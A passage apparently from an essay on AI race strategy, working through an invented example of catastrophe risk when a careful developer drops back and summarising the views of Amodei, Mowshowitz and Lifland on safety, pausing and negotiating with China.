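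The disagreement depends on whether the rival would use its lead to take enough extra precautions. Suppose, as an invented example, that two developers are equally likely to be first to automate their research. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful one is first and 40% if its rival is, so the overall risk is 30%. If the careful developer drops back and its rival is certain to be first, the overall risk rises to 40%, unless the rival takes more precautions. Dropping back reduces the overall risk only if those precautions bring the rival's risk below 30%.

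Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some reason to expect such a fall, since a developer with a longer lead can put more effort into safety. If the two companies are equally careful to begin with, any fall is enough. But a rival that doesn't believe in the danger may use its longer lead to increase capability instead.

Amodei writes that he believes AI can be safe, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that things will turn out well. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. He wants it to resume only if China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then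 as slowly as possible.
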